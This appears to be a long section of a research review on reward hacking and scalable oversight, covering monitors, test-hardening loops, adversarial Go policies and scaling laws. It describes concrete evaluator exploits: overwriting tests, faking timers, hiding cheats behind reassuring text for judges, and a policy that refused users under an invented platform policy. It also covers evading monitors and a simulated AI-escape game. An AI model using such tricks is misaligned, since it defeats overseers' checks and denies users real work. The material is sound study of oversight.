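Work on monitors supports the idea that the predictability of errors matters. A monitor is an additional evaluator that looks for signs of an exploit and lowers the reward when it finds them. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests.

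Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. The real monitors' mistakes followed a pattern that the policy learned, whereas random mistakes have no pattern to learn. Against language-model judges, for example, the policy surrounded the cheating code with reassuring explanations and printed test results. Frequent retraining might also protect an evaluator if it changes the pattern of mistakes faster than the policy can adapt.

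Wong and colleagues also compared several judges that had performed about equally well before training. The more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy and leave the policy better at the task. All of them were far larger than the policy, so the comparison doesn't show how a judge weaker than the policy would perform. A policy that had learned to fool one judge also fooled three others it hadn't been trained against, so replacing an evaluator with a different model may not remove an exploit.

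The monitors stayed fixed within each run, but one comparison resembles a single round of retraining. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, on outputs from three earlier runs in which the policy had learned to cheat. They then restarted the policy with the probe as its monitor. In repeats of those three runs, the policy never took up cheating, and its activations did not shift to avoid the probe. When the training data came in a different order, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the activations did shift. The probe was most reliable when the policy followed nearly the same training path as before, which developers can't count on when they retrain an evaluator for the next round.

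### When the evaluator learns to reject everything

Joint training can also fail without any exploit. In *RL Tango* (2025), a policy and an evaluator of about the same size, 7 or 8 billion parameters, took turns at reinforcement learning on maths problems. The evaluator wrote a judgement of each solution step, then an overall verdict. It earned its reward when the verdict agreed with the known correct answer, and no one labelled the individual steps.

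Early in training, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, and the evaluator quickly learned to answer "incorrect" every time. If 90% of solutions are wrong, that answer is right 90% of the time, but it gives the policy no useful guidance. The developers solved this by weighting each kind of solution, correct or wrong, in inverse proportion to the square root of its frequency. With nine wrong solutions for every correct one, each correct solution counts three times as much as each wrong one.

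With this change, the policy's accuracy on five competition-level benchmarks was on average 25.5% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary training on final answers. *RL Tango* argues that if either the policy or the evaluator lagged far behind the other, it would hold both back. That is a plausible reason to prefer evenly matched models, but the result comes from models of similar size, so it doesn't show how far behind the policy an evaluator can be. The policy was also rewarded for correct final answers throughout training, so the evaluator was never the only check on it.

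### Labels from disagreement

Both Cooper and Tango rely on known answers. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) added labels without known answers. They trained two reward models of 8 billion parameters on the same data in different orders, then trained an adversary of the same size to write answers that one reward model scored highly and the other scored very low.

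The researchers labelled the adversary's answers as worse than ordinary ones, added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the adversary could no longer find successful attacks. They could then train policies against the resulting reward models for three times as many steps as usual before reward hacking appeared.

Disagreement is a good label only when it is extreme. Its correlation with true quality, as measured by a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator, was only −0.05 on ordinary answers but −0.70 on the adversary's answers. The method works because the adversary searches for answers with enough disagreement to be informative.

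Like a cautious ensemble, the method misses any exploit that both reward models score highly. So when attacks stopped succeeding, this showed only that the developers had closed the exploits the search could find. The longer policy training is better evidence of robustness.

Bukharin and colleagues strengthened the evaluator before training the final policy, not during training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) did the same with policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Policies trained against the strengthened reward models stayed closer to their starting points, and a language-model judge preferred their answers.

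### Weaker models that repair the tests

When the evaluator is a suite of tests, developers can correct it by rewriting its code. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated this with a loop of three steps:

1. A "hacker" model tries to pass the tests without doing the task.
2. A "fixer" model edits the tests so that they reject the exploit.
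3. A "solver" model, or an existing correct solution, confirms that honest work still passes.

Gemini 3 Flash played both the hacker and the fixer. The researchers then attacked the repaired tests with two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. One set of tasks came from KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors. A model can cheat on these tasks by replacing the clock with one that always reads zero, which makes any program look infinitely fast.

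In some versions of the loop, the hacker could read the code of the tests. In some, a repair made for one task became available to the others. The table gives the share of 49 attacks by each stronger model that succeeded on one KernelBench task:

| Version of the loop | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 76% | 61% |
| Hacker cannot read the tests, repairs not shared | 20% | 61% |
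| Hacker cannot read the tests, repairs shared | 0% | 6% |
| Hacker can read the tests, repairs not shared | 0% | 0% |
| Hacker can read the tests, repairs shared | 0% | 0% |

The model that repaired the tests was equally skilled in every row. It gave no protection against Claude Opus 4.7 when it worked without the code or shared repairs, but it stopped every attack when it had access to the code. In this experiment, information more than made up for weaker general skill.

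The loop's final tests rejected every honest solution that the stronger models wrote. The loop had checked its repairs only against a reference solution, which did not use the standard method of submitting such programs. Gemini 3 Flash then relaxed the two repairs responsible, and honest solutions passed about as often as before the repairs. The figures above come from these relaxed tests.

On a more varied set of 77 computing tasks from Terminal Bench, the improvement was smaller. The success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks fell from 39% to 17%, while the pass rate of its honest attempts fell from 76% to 65%. Exploits devised by people were harder to stop. Their success rate fell only from 50% to 39%, since the loop can repair only what its hacker finds. One task could not be repaired, however skilfully the tests were written. The model had to overwrite a file several times before deleting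 it, but the tests had no access to the underlying disk and so could not distinguish this from ordinary deletion.

The attackers in these experiments could not read the tests, whereas the hacker in the most successful versions could. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, also tested attackers with the same access. They used GPT-5.6-Luna to repair tests for 102 Terminal Bench tasks, after moving the tests to a separate environment that the attacker could not modify. These are the success rates of attacks by the stronger Claude Opus 5:

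| State of the tests | Attacker cannot read the tests | Attacker can read the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment, no repairs | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Repairs by the weaker model helped in both cases, and honest attempts passed almost as often as before (91.2%, down from 93.1%). But when the attacker had the same information, most attacks still succeeded. Results for a policy in training would probably fall between the two columns. The policy might never have access to the code, but it would learn something about what the tests check from many thousands of scored attempts.

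Repeated rounds were useful because some exploits appeared only after the fixer had blocked others. In one KernelBench task, the program had to average a large array of numbers. The hacker wrote a program that gave correct answers while the tests checked them and returned zeros while the tests measured its speed. The fixer made the tests also check the answers during timing. The hacker then computed the correct answer once and reused it, which worked because every timed run had the same input. The fixer then supplied a new input for each run, and the hacker's next three attempts failed.

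Zeng and colleagues also tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks in advance and making a single repair, with the same checks to protect honest solutions. When Claude Opus 5 had access to the tests, 83.3% of its attacks still succeeded after the single repair, compared with 63.1% after repeated repair. Repeated repair cost about six times as much, so the extra computation may explain some of the difference.

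In both sets of experiments, the researchers told the attackers to cheat but did not train them against the tests, so the attackers could not refine an exploit over thousands of steps as a policy in training can. Zeng and colleagues leave the use of their loop during reinforcement learning to future work.

### Was the whole evaluating side ever weaker?

An evaluator and its label source together form an evaluating system, and the system can be stronger than the policy even when the evaluator is not. The experiments differ in where that strength came from:

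| Experiment | Evaluator | Source of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | About 2.6 to 6 times smaller than the policy | Gold evaluator 17 times larger than the policy |
| Hong and colleagues | Same size as the policy or 1.5 times larger | Program with the correct answers |
| *RL Tango* | About the same size as the policy | Correct answers |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Same size as the adversary | Disagreement between reward models, added to labels from a larger model |
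| Zhong and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues | Test programs | Attacks and repairs by models weaker than the attackers |

None of these experiments trained a policy over several rounds against an evaluating system that was, as a whole, weaker than the policy. Wolf and colleagues come closest in the relative size of the evaluator, but their label source was much stronger than the policy. Kirchner and colleagues used far smaller evaluators in their prover-verifier experiments, but those experiments also depended on correct answers.

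The hacker-fixer loops come closest to testing a less skilled evaluator, since weaker models found the exploits and wrote the repairs. But the evaluating side had advantages that a weaker model might lack elsewhere. It started from working tests, had reference solutions to most of the tasks, and could run the submitted programs to see what they did. It also faced attackers that did not learn from one round to the next.

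A direct test would need a policy that keeps training between corrections and a label source that is less skilled than the policy and has no access to correct answers. It would also need a reliable measure of true quality that is kept out of the training loop. Maths problems with hidden answers would be suitable. Each round, a small model could label the policy's solutions to retrain an equally small evaluator, while the researchers used the answers only to measure the exploitation gap. Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence that a small evaluator can contain a larger policy will come mostly from evaluators with strong label sources.

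## Can a more capable evaluator still be exploited?

The most thorough tests of the opposite situation, in which the evaluator is far more skilled than the system trained against it, come from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo corresponds to the evaluator, and it stayed fixed while the adversary trained, as an evaluator does within a round of co-adaptation. The adversary corresponds to the policy, its win rate against KataGo to the score, and its skill at Go to true quality.

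### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The amount of search, measured in visits per move, determines how much computation KataGo uses for each judgement. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

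The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After Wang and colleagues added a rule to prevent such passes, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it found a different exploit. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. This adversary also beat the original KataGo:

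| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most games with about 2,400 times as much. At that level, 10 million visits per move, one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the adversary. This cycle contradicts the linear capability ordering that the oversight-league proposal assumes. By a rough count, the adversary's network also had a fiftieth as many parameters as KataGo's, and Wang and colleagues estimate that its training used 14% as much computation.

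The adversary had more information than a policy in ordinary training, which receives only scores. It could query KataGo's network about any position while planning its moves. But it needed this access only to find the exploit. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a program.

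A small adversary network had little alternative to exploitation because it had no realistic chance of beating KataGo by playing better Go, whereas a chatbot can often raise its score by giving better answers. The results therefore show that a much more skilled system can still have serious exploits, but not how often a policy would use them if it could also raise its score by doing the task better.

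### Why skill and worst-case reliability come apart

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of a game that it loses to the adversary. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures its ring of stones, but people can easily prevent the capture by first taking the adversary's smaller group inside the ring.

KataGo's developer offers an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later attempts to fix the problem. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it gets little practice with them. They also come in an enormous number of varieties, which differ in size, in how firmly the stones connect and in what lies inside. What KataGo learns from ordinary fights between groups does not seem to carry over well enough to rings.

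Suppose that a ring of stones decides one self-play game in 100,000 and that KataGo always misplays it. Correcting the mistake would change the result of at most 0.001% of games, so training would do little to correct it. But an adversary that can produce a ring in every game would win every time by exploiting the same mistake. General skill is an average over the situations that usually arise, so a program with high general skill can still lose to an adversary that chooses the situations.

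A more skilled version of a program may not be safer against a particular attack. The adversary trained to beat the latest KataGo did poorly against an early, much weaker version. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that different versions have different weaknesses, not that weaker versions are generally safer.

### Retraining KataGo against its adversaries

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each one:

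- KataGo's developer had started a small share of its self-play games, at most a few tenths of a percent, from positions with rings.
- Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.
- They built a new program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's convolutional network, which works mainly with local patterns.

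The defended versions of KataGo beat the original adversary almost every time, but not the new ones:

| Defended program | New adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Adversary's training as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | 59% | 42% | 26% |
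| Vision transformer | not reported | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the transformer had little training and its adversary started from the original adversary. The additional training needed to beat the transformer took less computation than training the transformer itself.

The nine rounds closely resemble co-adaptation. In each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the newest adversary in more than 95% of games and kept beating the older ones. The next adversary then found another kind of ring, often one that people could barely tell from the last. KataGo seems to learn a separate penalty for each kind of ring, whereas amateurs have, in effect, a single penalty that covers them all. This is like the toy case with ten exploits and four penalties, but with far more exploits.

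Retraining made KataGo harder to exploit but weaker in ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, using 5% of the retrained version's training computation. This adversary won 81% of games against the retrained version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. In ordinary play at 4,096 visits, the original KataGo beat the retrained version in 66% of games.

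In the nine rounds, training adversaries to find new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think KataGo might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks, though nobody knows how many would be enough. If they are right, finding attacks with less computation could matter more than further gains in skill.

They also found an exploit that doesn't involve rings. One adversary leads KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from recapturing. The adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. KataGo's developer says the rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The network had all the information it needed but had not learned to use it, and according to the developer, its predictions in the exploited positions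 don't change when the rule does.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) later combined the two types of network. They trained this mixed network and a conventional one on the same million human games. Each then played 720 games against the original ring-building adversary, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary won 70% of games against the conventional network and 24% against the mixed one. The mixed network was also better at ordinary Go.

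But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network. The transformer program of Tseng and colleagues had looked even safer at this stage, losing only 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits. A new adversary trained against it then beat it in 78% of games with far more search. The mixed network's result is therefore encouraging evidence about one known exploit, but not about exploits that a new adversary might find.

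### Policies that learned to deceive stronger judges

Language-model judges can have similar weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold evaluator. It gave answers to a wide range of requests a score from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges on these scores. The answer-only judges had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. The main reasoning judges had 4 or 8 billion and also learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning. The researchers then trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against each judge, without retraining the judges.

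All the policies trained against answer-only judges eventually became severely overoptimised, although larger judges delayed this. With reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

Despite this apparent success, the researchers found when they read the answers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse requests. When a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the model claimed that the platform's policy forbade writing text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, an assessment that praised the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The model used this strategy consistently in the about 100 outputs that the researchers inspected.

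The gold evaluator had about 15 times as many parameters as the policy and never scored it during training, but it still gave the strategy high scores. Rewriting the evaluator's instructions to warn against the strategy didn't help. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, another judge that had no part in the training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares models' answers, GPT-4.1 rated the policy's outputs above those of a Gemini 2.0 model about 90% of the time. That placed the policy above Gemini 2.5 and slightly below OpenAI's o3. These judges date from 2025, so the same outputs may not work on newer ones.

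The exploitation gap would not have revealed this failure. The training judge gave the policy nearly the maximum score, and the gold evaluator's score also rose, so the gap would have been small even though the user received no essay.

The policy may have found a weakness in the gold evaluator because its training judge had copied that weakness while learning to imitate the evaluator's reasoning. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without the gold evaluator's written reasoning. At 4 billion parameters, agreement with the gold evaluator was 85.1 without the written reasoning and 85.9 with it, where 100 is perfect agreement. But the policies trained against the judges that lacked it learned to exploit only those judges, and their gold scores fell. Such copying might also help to explain why Raychev and colleagues found that answer-only judges produced the higher-rated stories,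 since their gold evaluator was itself an answer-only model.

Training policies against judges that used more computation per judgement raised the policies' gold scores on average. Liu and colleagues compared judges that had learned to write about 43, 200 or 982 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word). The judges that reasoned longer also agreed more with the gold evaluator. But the gold evaluator could itself be deceived, so it is unclear from these scores how much of the increase came from better answers.

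### Several evaluators and a few correct answers

If a policy exploits the weaknesses of one evaluator, developers might average the verdicts of several. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested this on grade-school maths problems without using correct answers for training. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, began by judging its own solutions. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct.

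At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the correct answers. With much longer training, however, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic, with claims that they were correct or many repetitions of the final answer.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of the policy itself and three frozen models from other families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the policy could also exploit an averaged score when the labels were noisy.

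Giving the evaluator a few correct answers helped much more. With the correct answers for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. With only 1%, it declined slightly but did not collapse. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness.

The random penalties discussed earlier are another possible explanation. Suppose an exploit raises the probability of "Yes" for a wrong solution to 99%, compared with 90% for an honest, correct one. This increases the reward by about 0.095. If the evaluator is given the correct answer, it might assign the wrong solution a probability of only 1 in 100,000, which makes the reward 11.4 points lower than for the honest solution. If 1% of the problems come with answers, the exploit adds 0.094 to the average reward through the other 99% but subtracts 0.114 through that 1%, so it lowers the average overall.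 The policy cannot see which problems come with answers, so it cannot limit the exploit to the others.

### Evaluators too strict to teach

An evaluator can also be too demanding for the policy to learn from. In many current training methods, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes each answer more or less likely according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. Liu and colleagues used groups of eight. If the evaluator gives all eight answers the lowest score, every score equals the average and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Best-of-n sampling has the same problem, because choosing among answers with equal scores is no better than choosing at random.

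Suppose the evaluator either passes or fails each answer, and the policy's answers pass independently with the same probability:

| Chance that one answer passes | Groups of eight in which every answer fails |
|---|---|
| 10% | 43% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% |

At a 0.1% pass rate, fewer than one group in a hundred gives the policy any training signal. If the few passes are mostly exploits because the policy can't yet produce honest answers that meet the standard, training will mainly reinforce exploits. An evaluator that passes everything is equally uninformative.

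Researchers who evolve competing populations of programs call this problem *disengagement*. For example, one population might be sorting programs and the other test cases that evolve to defeat them. If the tests become so hard that every program fails, all the programs are equally fit, so selection can't favor any of them and they drift at random. One remedy is to weaken the tests deliberately, for example by giving a test the most credit when it defeats many programs but not all of them.

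Wang and colleagues faced the same problem when they trained Go adversaries to exploit KataGo. A randomly initialised network would have lost almost every game to the latest KataGo and learned less than it could from a weaker opponent, so they started it against an early version that used no search. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they moved it to a stronger opponent, until it faced the latest KataGo with 131,072 visits. They also trained the adversary to make additional predictions, such as who would control each point on the board, so it could learn even from games it lost.

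An evaluator can also look more robust than it is when an adversary's training stalls. In the nine rounds by Tseng and colleagues, three adversaries won relatively few games against the versions of KataGo they trained against. The final adversary later beat those same versions, so the researchers think the three earlier adversaries had become stuck in training.

A near-perfect discriminator can cause a similar problem in a generative adversarial network. It detects the difference between real and generated outputs so clearly that it scores every generated output close to zero, whereas the discriminators in the earlier bound were too small to detect a difference. In the original form of GAN training, the generator tries to reduce log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's score between 0 and 1. Discriminators usually calculate D by squashing an unrestricted number into that range, and the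 strength of the learning signal through that number equals D. The signal is therefore 5,000 times weaker at D = 0.0001 than at D = 0.5.

Developers can instead train the generator to increase log D, which gives a signal of strength 1 − D, or nearly 1 when the discriminator rejects everything. But if the discriminator's raw score is the same for slightly better and slightly worse outputs, the signal still doesn't show which way to change the generator.

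The difficulty therefore comes from scores that don't separate the policy's attempts, rather than from the evaluator's skill. A weak policy can still learn from a highly skilled evaluator that gives partial credit. Liu and colleagues had judges assign whole-number scores, but used the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If a judge puts 70% on a score of 2 and 30% on a score of 3, the answer earns 2.3, which distinguishes it from one that earns 2.1. Finer scores give the policy more to learn from, but they can also help it find exploits step by step.

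Even with better detection, penalising whatever a monitor detects can teach a policy to conceal bad behaviour instead of giving it up. An evaluator therefore doesn't need to be more skilled in general than the policy it scores, and being more skilled doesn't guarantee that it can't be exploited. KataGo was far more skilled in general than the opponent that beat it, while a policy that judged its own work, and so had no lead, remained accurate once it could check 1% of that work against correct answers.

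## What happens as both sides are scaled up?

Developers keep replacing policies with more capable ones, so an evaluator that holds up against one policy may fail against the next. Whether it fails depends on which of its capacities must grow with the policy, and how fast.

### Oversight as a match between rated players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how fast an evaluator's general skill has to grow. They treat oversight as a game between an evaluator and a policy that tries to get past it, and they give each side an Elo rating for that game. If the policy's rating is D points higher, the evaluator wins with probability

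1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

An evaluator with the same rating as the policy wins 50% of games. It wins about 9% if the policy is 400 points ahead, and about 1% if the policy is 800 points ahead.

Engels and colleagues measured how much each extra point of general skill adds to a model's rating in a particular game, once as evaluator and once as policy. For general skill, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers. A 400-point lead there means that people prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 91% of the time.

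These two slopes determine how much the evaluator must improve to keep up with the policy. Suppose each point of general skill adds 1 point to the policy's rating in the game and 2 points to the evaluator's. If the policy gains 100 points of general skill, the evaluator needs to gain only 50 to keep the odds the same. With the slopes reversed, it would need 200. If general skill doesn't help the policy in that game at all, the evaluator doesn't need to improve.

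The slopes differed considerably between the four games:

| Game | What the evaluator has to do | Effect of general skill |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one hidden enemy among the players | Helps both sides, the evaluator more |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing two debaters | Helps the evaluator, hardly affects the debaters |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that the policy has hidden in a program | Helps both sides, the policy more |
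| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Helps the evaluator, hardly affects the policy |

In Debate, skill probably helps the debater defending the right answer as much as the one defending the wrong answer. In Wargames, models of all strengths tried roughly the same strategies. The steep slope for the policy in Backdoor Code is less worrying than it looks. More capable models were more likely to write a hidden flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no harder to detect, so their advantage should disappear once every policy can write a working flaw.

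Extra skill can also stop mattering. In a simple counting game that Engels and colleagues used as a test, ratings stopped rising once the models had found the winning strategy. Extra skill also stops mattering for a policy that faces a sound check, such as Freivalds' test.

For a policy 400 general points above the evaluator, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight succeeds 9.4% of the time in Wargames, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in Debate. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

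I put more weight on the differences in slope than on these percentages. The models' general ratings ranged only from 1,103 to 1,377, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The researchers also instructed the models to evade oversight rather than training them to do so. A policy trained against the evaluator for thousands of steps might do better than its general skill suggests.

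### Chains of evaluators

The estimates above already allow for a chain of evaluators. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted evaluator of a still stronger one. The chain succeeds only if every link does, so its probability of success is the product of the links' probabilities.

Suppose the final policy is 800 general points above the first evaluator, and general skill helps both sides equally. The result then depends on whether the game favours the evaluator when both sides have the same general skill:

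| Number of links | Game favours neither side | Game favours the evaluator by 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

In the neutral game, the evaluator wins less than half the time at every link, however small the difference in skill, so each extra link lowers its overall chance of success. In the favourable game, it has a 76% chance at each of four links, which is much better than one attempt at the full 800 points. With eight links, the extra chances to fail outweigh the improvement at each link.

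Chains can therefore extend an evaluator's advantage to larger differences in skill, but they don't create that advantage. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where general skill helps the evaluator more, the best number of links rises as the difference grows. In Backdoor Code, two links beat one only within a limited range.

The calculation treats failures at different links as independent, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real failures may not be. If the first evaluator approves a model with a hidden fault, that model then oversees the next model, and the fault could affect every later link.

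### Coverage when policies get more tools

An evaluator may also have to cover more kinds of quality as the policy's abilities grow. As described earlier, Wang and Huang count one component for each tool and one for each interacting pair, so coverage falls as developers add tools. The earlier figures assumed that every pair interacts. If only a share *a* of the pairs do, and the evaluator has one check for each of T tools,

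coverage = T ÷ (T + a × T(T − 1)/2)

Suppose one pair in ten interacts. Ten tools form 45 pairs, so there are 4.5 interactions on average, and the ten checks cover 10 of 14.5 components, or 69%. A hundred tools form 4,950 pairs, so the hundred checks cover 100 of 595 components, or 17%. With 1,000 tools, coverage is 2%. A larger fixed number of checks per tool would raise these percentages, but coverage would still tend to zero as the number of tools grows.

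Wang and Huang expect spending on evaluation to fall behind because connecting each new tool takes about the same effort, while testing it with every existing tool takes more effort as the number of tools grows.

This result depends on two assumptions that may not hold. One is that the share of interacting pairs stays constant. At 100 tools, one pair in ten means each tool interacts with about ten others. If each tool still interacted with only ten others at 1,000 tools, coverage would stay at 17% instead of falling to 2%. Programmers often try to limit interactions this way, because large programs otherwise become too hard to maintain.

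The other assumption is that every component needs its own check, which takes some minimum amount of resources. This assumption fails if the evaluator generalises. Suppose a chatbot arranges trips with a calendar, a currency converter and dozens of booking tools. A single check that the dates and currencies leaving one tool match what the next one expects would cover every pair of tools. The number of checks needed would then depend on how many kinds of interaction there are, which may grow much more slowly than the number of pairs. But evaluators aren't guaranteed to generalise this way. KataGo seemed to learn a separate defence against each kind of ring.

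Wang and Huang acknowledge that components can be correlated, in which case effort on a covered component also improves an uncovered one. This reduces neglect of the uncovered component but eliminates it only if the correlation is perfect.

They also claim that hacking grows more severe without limit as coverage falls, which doesn't follow from their model. Take the earlier example, in which the quality of each component is the square root of the effort spent on it and the designers value all components equally. If λ, the influence of the score on the policy's behaviour, is 0.9, total quality falls short of what the same effort could have achieved by these amounts:

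| Tools | Coverage | Shortfall in total quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 13% |
| 100 | 17% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 31% |

The shortfall eventually shrinks because a few covered components can't usefully absorb all of the policy's effort. Reducing λ also shrinks it a lot, to only 5% with 100 tools and λ at 0.5. Coverage may therefore not have to keep pace if developers can get the policy to adopt more of their aims. The theoretical model covers a single period, so it doesn't show how far retraining would help.

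### Does checking stay easier than generating?

The *generation-verification gap* is how much a model's judgement of answers can improve on the answers themselves. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures it as the increase in accuracy from keeping only the answers that a verifier rates highly. If a policy is right 60% of the time and the selected answers are right 70% of the time, the gap is 10 percentage points. The relative gap divides those 10 points by the 40 points of possible improvement, which gives 25%.

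With some verification methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the model's training compute, but the absolute gap did not. When one model checked another's answers, a better verifier widened the gap and a better policy narrowed it.

Song and colleagues also repeatedly trained models on their own selected answers. The gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, and more capable models didn't take longer to get there. A larger model may therefore gain more from checking its own work, but it still runs out of useful corrections unless it gets new information.

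In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. A judge with 72 billion parameters rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B was less than half the judge's size, so having more parameters wasn't enough to keep the judge effective.

Weaker models tended to make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger ones more often made an early error, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. A more skilled judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard maths problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

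Although the judge catches a much smaller share of the stronger policy's errors, it may still accept fewer wrong answers from that policy overall, because the policy makes fewer errors. For illustration, if the weaker policy were wrong 60% of the time and the stronger one 20%, then at the rejection rates above, wrong answers that the judge accepts would make up 19% of the weaker policy's output and 17% of the stronger one's. Optimising a policy against the judge could favour the errors the judge misses, but this experiment didn't test that.

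The advantage of checking can also disappear because the policy has learned the same thing. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught language models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed as they saw the facts more often. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern on real facts. They were better at recognising than recalling facts with moderate coverage on the web, but could do both for widely covered facts. For factual questions, an evaluator with the same training as the policy may therefore have only a temporary lead.

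### More computation for each judgement

When the policy and the evaluator have similar knowledge, developers can still give the evaluator more time. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried this with mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They used scores from human experts to train an evaluator to list the faults in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a policy against the evaluator, retrained the evaluator on the policy's new proofs, and repeated the cycle.

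The policy and the evaluator were the same size. In each round the policy started as a copy of the evaluator, and from the second round on, the evaluator started from a model that combined the skills of both.

As the policy improved, its errors became more subtle and experts needed longer to label them. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labels:

1. The evaluator analyses each new proof many times, independently.
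2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, further checks vote on whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive these checks, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives, it gets full marks.
4. Shao and colleagues discard any remaining proofs or send them to experts.

Repetition can make up for a low chance of finding a fault. If one analysis finds it 10% of the time, at least one of 64 independent analyses will find it 99.9% of the time. If the chance per analysis is only 1%, the combined chance falls to 47%. Finding a fault with 95% probability takes 29 analyses in the first case and 299 in the second. The computation used for verification therefore has to grow about tenfold each time the policy's errors become ten times harder to spot.

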